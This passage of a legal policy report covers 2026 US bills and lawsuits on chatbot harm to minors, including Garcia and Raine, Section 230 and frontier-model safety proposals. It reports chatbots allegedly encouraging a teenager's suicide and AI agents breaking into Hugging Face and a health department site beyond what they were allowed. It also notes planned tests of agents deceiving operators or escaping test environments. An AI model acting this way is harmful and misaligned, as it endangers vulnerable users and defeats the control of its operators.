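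The formula is still useful because it shows which facts a company should collect. A company that has never tested its detector cannot explain why it thought a better one wasn't worth buying. This supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's recommendation to combine a duty of care with mandatory testing whose results are published.

Supporters often compare chatbots with ordinary products. In June 2026, one told the Senate that cars, toaster ovens and blankets all have safety standards (Congressional Record, 2026). But a toaster standard usually sets a specific test that an engineer can run in a laboratory, so the comparison supports rules about chatbots better than it supports a duty of care.

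### The House leaves the duty out

On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267–117 for the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, which includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The bill would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and deceptive financial practices.

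The House's list omits suicide, eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. Platforms would have to offer controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use, but would not have to make those features reasonably safe.

A separate part of the KIDS Act, the SAFE BOTS Act, covers chatbots. The package requires them to disclose that they are not human, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and to have new parental controls, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). *Congress Moves on AI Chatbot Safety*, a summary of the March version, describes a crisis protocol and disclosure to users under 17 at the start of the first interaction and whenever they ask. These are specific features, much like those in California's SB 243, so a company could include them all and still build a chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence.

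The KIDS Act is tougher than the Senate bill in some ways. Its KOSA section applies when a platform "should have known" that a user was a minor, and it requires a yearly independent audit. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the "should have known" standard would probably cover facts that a reasonably diligent company would have learned. The SAFE BOTS Act uses the same standard. Under that standard, the operator would have difficulty claiming it did not know that the 15-year-old was a minor, because she mentioned her tenth-grade homework after claiming to be 19.

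The bill overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and it expressly preserves state tort and product liability law and any state law that gives minors greater protection. Adam's Law would therefore probably survive. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, said states could pass stronger laws "including those with a duty of care".

Before the House vote, Blumenthal and Senator Maria Cantwell objected that the House bill covered fewer platforms, according to *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026). After the bill passed the House, Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Blackburn, 2026).

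Their complaint about the missing duty has some merit, because a platform could adopt a sensible policy against drug dealers, enforce it well, and still leave its most addictive features unchanged. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, went further and warned that the House bill would shield social media companies in court. That seems overstated, because the bill preserves tort claims. However, a company could tell a jury that meeting a federal standard showed reasonable care.

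Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate had not passed KOSA since the committee's vote, and KOSA's supporters hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill. Both bills expire if they are not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The dispute divides the two chambers more than the two parties, since KOSA had 75 cosponsors in the Senate and a supporter said in June that the White House had signaled support for its duty of care.

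### The duty in AI bills

Blackburn has proposed a duty for AI companies as well. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as Nonnecke notes, includes a duty of care for chatbots. Blackburn's published outline would have developers prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users and would let the FTC write rules on minimum safeguards. It would also allow the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties to sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Unlike KOSA, it would therefore let injured people go to court without waiting for an agency. (Bills in Congress also propose duties against catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.)

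Other proposals began as model bills, which advocacy groups write for legislators to adapt. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* would require operators to use reasonable care to protect minors and to put minors' safety ahead of engagement and revenue. Operators could not prove reasonable care just by following industry norms, the same principle Hand applied to the tugs. A user who told the chatbot what grade she was in would count as a known minor. Developers would have to give operators the documentation and tools to meet the duty.

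The institute's bill adds two provisions that go well beyond a duty of care. A company could not release a chatbot until an evaluator chosen by the state had certified it. The company would also be liable for any actual injury the chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care and no safer design was available.

Such liability without fault, called strict liability, is also the core of the *People-First Chatbot Bill*. The January 2026 version (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) gives a chatbot provider "a duty to ensure that the use of its chatbot does not cause injury" and protects adults as well as children. Legislators had introduced the bill in seven states by July, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), one of the groups behind it. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version on July 9, EPIC (2026) reported.

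| Proposal | Standard | Who enforces for the public | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA, Senate version | Reasonable care in design features | FTC, for the duty of care | None |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm | FTC, with federal and state attorneys general for defective products | Yes, for defective products |
| *Safe AI for Kids Act* | Reasonable care toward minors, plus strict liability for injuries to any user | State attorney general | Yes, with at least $7,500 per violation available instead of actual damages |
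| *People-First Chatbot Bill*, January model | Strict liability for injuries | Attorney general, district attorneys and municipalities | Yes, for privacy and disclosure violations; injuries probably through product liability law |

The invented safeguard prevented four of 10 injuries, leaving six, or $30 million of harm. A company that installed it would owe that $30 million under strict liability, but would owe nothing under a duty of care if it had no other reasonable precaution to take.

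Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether a safeguard was worth its cost. The company makes that calculation itself, knowing that it will pay for its mistakes. But the court must still decide whether the chatbot caused each injury, which may be the hardest question. A company could also refuse to serve teenagers if it expects to pay more in damages than they bring in.

### The objection that the duty is vague

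Opponents argue that a platform cannot know in advance which features the FTC will consider unreasonable. A notification might help one teenager stay in touch with friends and keep another awake until 3 a.m.

Supporters can reply that drivers, doctors and manufacturers already live with this uncertainty, because they owe reasonable care without having a complete list of what it requires. The harms listed in KOSA are also more specific than "unreasonable harm" would be, and several refer to diagnosable conditions or existing crimes.

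This reply is convincing for suicide and sexual exploitation, but less so for "patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage", because a regulator could bring a case without identifying anyone who became ill. Courts also demand more precision from laws that affect speech. Congress could reduce the problem by having the FTC publish examples of adequate precautions. The Senate bill already requires such guidance on when a platform "knows" that a user is a minor.

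### Pressure to suppress lawful speech

Senator Rand Paul told the Senate in 2024 that KOSA "promises to be Pandora's box of unintended consequences", according to the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). He fears that a platform threatened with penalties over teenage anxiety will remove anything that might upset teenagers, including news and discussion of mental illness. Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), who supports other child safety bills, worries that the government could use KOSA against LGBTQ young people, especially because he believes the current FTC is targeting transgender children.

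Under the First Amendment, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. They apply a more forgiving test, intermediate scrutiny, to many restrictions that do not depend on content. If a rule about a product's design does not restrict speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it.

Several rulings show where courts have drawn these lines:

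| Ruling | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (Supreme Court, 2011) | No sales of violent video games to minors | Struck down, partly because California could not prove that the games caused harm |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Companies had to assess and mitigate the risk of children seeing harmful material | Blocked |
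| *CCIA v. Paxton* (federal court in Texas, 2024) | Platforms had to keep minors from material that promotes harms such as self-harm | Blocked, with criticism of undefined terms such as "glorifying" |
| *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (Supreme Court, 2025) | Age checks on pornography sites | Upheld under intermediate scrutiny |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Limits on personalized feeds and "like" counts for minors | Let the feed limits stand but blocked the rule on "like" counts |

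The 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling is the most worrying for KOSA because it concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which was also presented as a law about product design. The court focused instead on the code's requirement that companies judge what content might harm children. A lower court later blocked the whole code, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in March 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Congress Converges on Children's Online Safety as House Passes KIDS Act* (2026). The article's headline wrongly describes a committee vote that month as passage by the House.

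KOSA's defenders answer that the bill is about features. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* argues that it deals only with how platforms design and operate their products, not with what people may say. The 2025 amendment on protected speech and the ruling on personalized feeds both support this reading. For example, if the FTC sued over autoplay at midnight, it would not need to object to any particular video.

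A case about eating disorders would be harder to separate from content. An endless feed of cat videos and one of starvation tips have the same design, but only the second is likely to contribute to an eating disorder. The FTC would have to show that the feature was unreasonable without relying on the videos' content, or persuade a court that the restriction survives a stricter test. *Brown* suggests that a correlation between a feature and an illness might not be enough under strict scrutiny.

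The line between design and speech is even less clear for chatbots, because the product is largely words. Memory, session limits and messages that draw a user back are design features, but a rule about how a chatbot answers a question about sexuality is much closer to regulating speech. A chatbot duty would be safest if it focused on those features and on narrow dangers such as encouraging suicide. Even then, a bar on using the duty against protected speech would not remove the pressure on companies, since an FTC investigation is expensive even if the agency never wins.

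### The burden on small firms

A company with six employees lacks the lawyers that large companies have to document why each design choice was reasonable. Nonnecke answers that the duty adjusts to circumstances, so a court would be unlikely to expect as much of a startup as of a company with far more money. The Senate bill makes one explicit allowance, giving platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users 21 days to respond to reports of harm instead of 10.

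Hand's formula supports Nonnecke's answer, perhaps too strongly. A startup with 20,000 teenage users and the same injury rate as the larger company would expect one injury every 10 years, and the crisis safeguard would prevent $200,000 of harm a year. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year to run regardless of the number of users, reasonable care does not require it.

That would reassure the startup, but its users would still face the same individual risk as everyone else. They may also be the teenagers who most need protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may gravitate toward chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of companion apps for romantic and sexual role-play.

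One solution is for the developer to build the safeguard once and supply it with the model. The cost to each operator would then fall, perhaps to under $200,000, and reasonable care would require even a small company to use it. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closest to this by requiring developers to give operators the tools to meet their duty, while KOSA's duty falls only on the platform.

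## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: duties set by courts

Congress has not enacted a duty of care for chatbots, but families can ask courts to apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, and many have done so since 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, was an early test of whether that law applies to chatbots.

### A mother's case against Character.AI

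In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked to several characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them asked him to stay faithful to her. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

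In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her right now. The character urged him to. He died by suicide soon afterward.

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, but in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to found Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired them both.

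Garcia's main claims concerned how the companies built and sold the app. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticized a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Judge Anne Conway ruled on the claims on May 21, 2025:

| Claim | Garcia's argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app lacked features such as age checks | Could proceed |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers | Could proceed |
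| Negligence | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control | Could proceed |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted they were real people or posed as therapists | Could proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | The company profited from her son's fees and personal data | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

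Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of the product and for aiding Character Technologies.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

The defendants argued mainly that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment barred all the claims.

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts usually don't treat words or ideas as products. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Conway considered the Character.AI app a product where the claims concern defects in the app itself, but not where they concern the "ideas or expressions" it contains. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

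The distinction between design and expression is hard to maintain because a skilled lawyer can rewrite almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about a missing safeguard. A missing age check is a design issue. A message urging a child to hurt himself is expression, but the lack of a filter to catch that message is also a design issue.

The defendants' free speech argument relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway let them raise that right, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

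Eric Goldman, a law professor who often criticizes such suits, thinks she got both points wrong. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, calls the split between design and expression "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The post also argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking.

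Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's words are speech. But treating them as speech would not end a case like Garcia's, because companies are liable for some of their own speech, including false advertising. The blog post also asserts that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them. That argument became much weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld mandatory age checks for pornography sites.

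### What the ruling did not decide

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant argues that the plaintiff should lose even if every fact in the complaint is true. She decided only that Garcia had a plausible case, leaving open whether the app was defective, whether Google knew of any danger, and whether the conversations caused Sewell's death.

Those questions would have come up at summary judgment, when both sides present evidence, and then before a jury. Google, for example, could have shown what it did about its employees' concerns after 2021. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

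Another judge may find that reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. At that stage, Conway could only keep the founders in the case, though supporters have sometimes overstated her ruling. The Center for Humane Technology, which backed the lawsuit, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that she "pierced the corporate veil", which would make the founders liable for their company's debts.

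Even so, the ruling meant Garcia might obtain internal documents and question executives under oath, and it gave the defendants a reason to negotiate.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

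Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company also told the court that AI entertainment had been costly to develop.

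According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, Character.AI owes more than $50 million and plans to auction its assets. Disney's opening bid is $20 million for a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property.

The bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. An injured user must instead file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and will usually be paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If the company raised only $20 million, owed $50 million, and had to treat every creditor equally, each would receive 40 cents on the dollar before lawyers' fees. Insurance or a better auction could increase that amount. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company listed more than 200 parties to notify and that no official committee yet represented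 its unsecured creditors.

Families who settled in January are safer in a bankruptcy if the company has already paid them, because a bankrupt company can generally recover only payments it made in the 90 days before filing. A family still waiting for an installment from the company would be another creditor. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which families are still waiting.

The halt on lawsuits ordinarily does not protect Google and the founders, because they are not bankrupt. In the 2024 Purdue Pharma opioid case, the Supreme Court also held that a bankruptcy plan cannot free such parties from liability without the claimants' consent. Conway's decision to let claims against Google proceed may therefore be the most useful part of her ruling for families who sue later.

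### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it about suicide for months. According to their complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company did not end the conversations.

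Their claims resemble Garcia's: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, along with a claim under California's unfair competition law. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its rules on conversations about suicide before he died.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 with several defenses:

- Adam misused the product. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using it for self-harm or evading its safeguards.
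- ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.
- He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told other people about them.
- Section 230 barred the claims.

The misuse defense is weak if OpenAI could foresee the misuse. Under product law, a manufacturer should plan for users' predictable mistakes, and teenagers predictably ignore terms of service. The referrals help OpenAI more, since they suggest it took some care. But the parents can reply that a safeguard that fires 100 times without changing the conversation shows the company could recognize the danger but had no second step.

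In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, came close to describing reasonable care. He accepted that perfection is "impossible" but called Adam's suicide "avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

The case is one of a large group and does not appear to have reached a jury by early December 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California and added four more on October 14. California courts have combined many of these into one coordinated proceeding so a single judge can handle the questions they share. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

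### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. In California, the plaintiff can instead show that the wrongdoing was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The chatbot need not be the only cause. But people often confide in a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and the defendant can argue that the crisis would have ended the same way without the chatbot.

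Courts traditionally made such cases even harder by treating suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance when the defendant should have foreseen the suicide.

Statistics help less than one might expect. Suppose that among teenagers in crisis who don't use a certain chatbot, 3 in 10,000 die by suicide in a year, and that among otherwise identical teenagers who do, the figure is 5 in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) The chatbot is then responsible for two of every five deaths among its users. For any one of those deaths, the probability that the chatbot caused it is

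(5 − 3) / 5 = 40%

Civil courts require a probability of more than 50% that the chatbot caused the death, so on these numbers alone every family would lose, even though the chatbot had caused 40% of the deaths. If 7 in 10,000 users died, the probability would be 4/7, or about 57%, and every family would win, including the three in seven whose child would have died anyway.

Evidence about the individual can break this deadlock, and it is unusually good in chatbot cases. A transcript may show a teenager hesitating and the chatbot talking him out of getting help. It may also show the chatbot urging him to get help, which is why OpenAI cites its referrals. The transcript can't show what he would have done without a chatbot to talk to.

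Users who survive can at least testify. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could argue that his illness caused the harm. He could answer that a defendant has to take an injured person as it finds him, so his vulnerability does not excuse conduct that made him worse. He would still have to separate the harm ChatGPT caused from the harm the illness would have caused by itself.

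State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. To win on that theory, a state has to prove that the claims were misleading, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Does Section 230 cover a model's own words?

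Section 230 protects online services from liability for other people's words, but not for their own. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as the service's own words or someone else's.

The argument against protection is that the company's own model, not a third party, composes what the chatbot says. When a character tells a boy to come home to her, that sentence comes from a model the company trained and runs on its own computers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube, when he observed that AI that generates poetry goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content. A remark in oral argument isn't binding, but companies' lawyers noticed it.

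The argument for Section 230 protection is that a chatbot's words come from other people, since the model learned them from text that others wrote and produces them in response to a user's prompt. Courts have long protected search engines that display excerpts from other sites. In its 2008 *Roommates.com* decision, the Ninth Circuit held that a site becomes a developer of unlawful content only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. If a user asks a chatbot for a libelous story about a neighbor and supplies the lie, the user has arguably contributed the unlawful part.

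The second argument works for a chatbot that quotes a web page accurately or repeats a user's own falsehood, but it works badly for a companion chatbot. When the chatbot asked Sewell to stay faithful, the request did not come from his prompts, and no identifiable author of the training text wrote it to him. A court that applied the statute as written would probably protect some outputs and not others. That would be untidy, but it would match how courts treat websites that mix their own articles with users' comments.

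Conway did not have to decide whether Section 230 applied, because the defendants had not made it one of their main defenses. To invoke the statute, an AI company would have to describe its model's answers as other people's information, which conflicts with claiming elsewhere that they are its own protected speech. OpenAI has raised Section 230 in *Raine*, so that case could produce a ruling. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the issue by early December 2026.

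### Design on trial

Plaintiffs can partly avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. The Ninth Circuit allowed this in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a suit by the parents of two boys who died in a car crash. The parents said a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Snap could be liable for its own filter whether or not anyone posted a picture.

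In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, because the companies were not on trial for what other users had posted. The defense pointed to other causes of her distress, including troubles at home, but the jurors found that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor.

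A verdict against a company over its product's design binds only the parties, and an appeals court may disagree about the law. But it shows that a jury can accept that design is a source of harm and that a vulnerable plaintiff's other problems do not excuse it. Chatbot plaintiffs may have an easier time with the design argument, because the company designs the product and its model also writes the harmful messages. The companies' best defense is the First Amendment, which is stronger against claims about a chatbot's words than against claims about features such as notifications.

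The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case that relied heavily on Meta's public statements about safety. The October suits against OpenAI resemble that case more than the Los Angeles one.

### Suits over the runaway agents

Unlike earlier plaintiffs, most people who sued over the agent break-ins of summer 2026 had never had a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

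The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. Its main aim is a court order against further break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

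Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains how LASST, the nonprofit, tries to block OpenAI's obvious defense that the agents did the hacking and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

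That law removes one defense, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted *knowingly*, which is difficult if the company learned of the attack days later from its victim. LASST could point to earlier signs that agents were escaping. It must also show that it is entitled to sue, since the computer crime law allows civil suits by owners and lessees of the computers or data, and the servers belonged to others. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

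A proposed class action that reached federal court two weeks later accuses OpenAI of improperly acquiring children's data and has little to do with agents.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI when the break-ins became public. His complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe for families when it was not. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The complaint expressly makes no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims and a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 per violation.

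On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site, and press reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated by then had caused no known harm outside the companies.

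Courts usually grant such an order only when the plaintiff is likely to win and waiting for a trial would cause harm that money cannot repair. OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models. Uthmeier can argue from this that the company itself sees the danger, while OpenAI can argue that nothing urgent is left to stop.

The larger problem is that the remedy may not fit the claim. Florida's consumer protection law covers misleading or unfair treatment of consumers. A finding of deception would naturally support an order to stop calling ChatGPT safe. But an order to stop training models would have to rest on unfairness or public nuisance, and it would have one county's judge decide which guardrails are good enough for a product used worldwide.

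| Suit | Main theory about the agents | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, September 29 | Unauthorized computer access | An order against further hacking |
| Florida, motion of September 28 | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, public nuisance | No new models without independent guardrails |
| Iowa, October 14 | A separate count over testing of autonomous agents, in a suit mainly about deception | Remedies under state law |
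| California, November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changed practices, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |

The California figure comes from Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. A court that counted each misled customer as a violation could reach a very large total, even though the figure is much smaller than the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

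None of these plaintiffs is an ordinary victim seeking compensation. Hugging Face has the clearest injury and is best placed to bring a simple negligence or computer-access claim.

### Writing liability into federal law

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, settling a question that Conway answered only provisionally. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, about two weeks after Garcia's testimony. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. A business that deployed someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

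If the Act had applied to Garcia's case, it would have settled whether an app is a product. In *Raine*, it would have weakened OpenAI's defense based on its terms of use. It would not have helped either family prove causation, and it could not have overridden a First Amendment defense.

| Proposal | What it would change | Effect on plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Makes AI systems products under federal law | Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue |
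| House Democrat's draft (October 2026) | Aims to make it easier to sue developers for damages | Helps people harmed by AI systems |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Removes Section 230 as a defense for generative AI | Clears one obstacle but creates no new right to sue |
| RISE Act (2025) | Shields developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish enough about them | Makes some suits harder |

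Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the House draft as a proposal for discussion, which is an earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act has reached. None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the 2023 bill expired when the Congress considering it ended.

The RISE Act, by contrast, assumes that a doctor who understands a tool's limits can catch its errors and should therefore be responsible for them. That is sensible for a medical tool with a trained user, but it would offer no guidance for a companion app, where the user is the person at risk and may be 14 years old.

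### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, set out a standard way to compare liability with regulation. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can choose its own precautions. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it causes, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only after someone is hurt.

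AI companies know their products better than any agency does, and lawsuits can extract that knowledge. Through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, a family can obtain test results and internal warnings that no statute requires a company to publish. Compensation also goes to the person who was harmed, whereas SB 53's penalties go to the state.

The suits have led to product changes without a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies barred minors from open-ended chats that November. Legislators and regulators were pressing both companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

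But nearly two years passed between Sewell's death and the settlement. During that time the app kept operating, and companies released several generations of models. Courts that take this long to define a duty will often be ruling on a product that no longer exists.

Settlements limit what the public learns from lawsuits over chatbot harm. A company facing embarrassing documents has a strong reason to pay before they come out in court, and a grieving family has good reasons to accept. The result is fair to both parties, but other developers learn very little from it about what reasonable care requires. Legislators could restrict secrecy about the danger while letting the payment and the family's details stay private.

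Character Technologies' bankruptcy is an example of Shavell's concern about companies that cannot pay. If a small operator expects one large judgment to put it out of business, liability for a second death deters it less than liability for the first. States address the same problem among drivers by requiring insurance, and they could do so for companion apps. Insurers would then have a reason to check a company's crisis protocol before covering it. The threat of a lawsuit gives far less protection against an AI agent attack on critical infrastructure, because the damage could exceed any policy a company could buy.

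## Bills in Congress for the most advanced models: testing, corrections and blocked releases

Lawsuits usually come after harm, but several 2026 proposals in Congress would let the federal government act earlier by testing the most advanced models, ordering developers to correct them, or blocking their release. Congress had enacted none of them by early December, and some had no legislative text.

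### The Senate talks

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks.

Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

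Negligence law requires an injured person to show that carelessness caused the injury. This duty could instead require developers to show, before anyone is hurt, that they are taking reasonable steps. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask for that proof.

The value of the right to sue depends on whether the model stays blocked during the case. If it does, a company could win after eight months with a model that is already obsolete. But if a judge lifts the block at the start, copies of the model's weights could be on thousands of computers by the time the government wins eight months later. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should hold.

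They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide to Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, later suggested that government experts could test whether a model helps to design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside evaluators could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from their test environments.

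Cantwell was not part of the negotiations and posted her concerns about them on X, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The talks had stopped by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

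### Warner's bill for early access

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board. Under his bill, developers would have to provide access to a model 45 days before releasing it, and report incidents within 30 days or 72 hours, depending on the incident. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but only if its developer volunteers.

An extra 15 days would help but would not solve every timing problem. If testers found a serious flaw on day 35, the company would have ten days to fix it or delay the launch. Developers also update their models often, sometimes to fix a safety problem, and a 45-day wait for every update would leave the flawed version in use for longer. A law like this therefore needs a good definition of what counts as a new model.

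Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it on September 29, the day six companies signed the White House accord. That morning, Everett and Gold had quoted him as "frustrated" that his own talks had produced no agreement. He did want a federal standard, but one that would "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

### The FRONTIER Act

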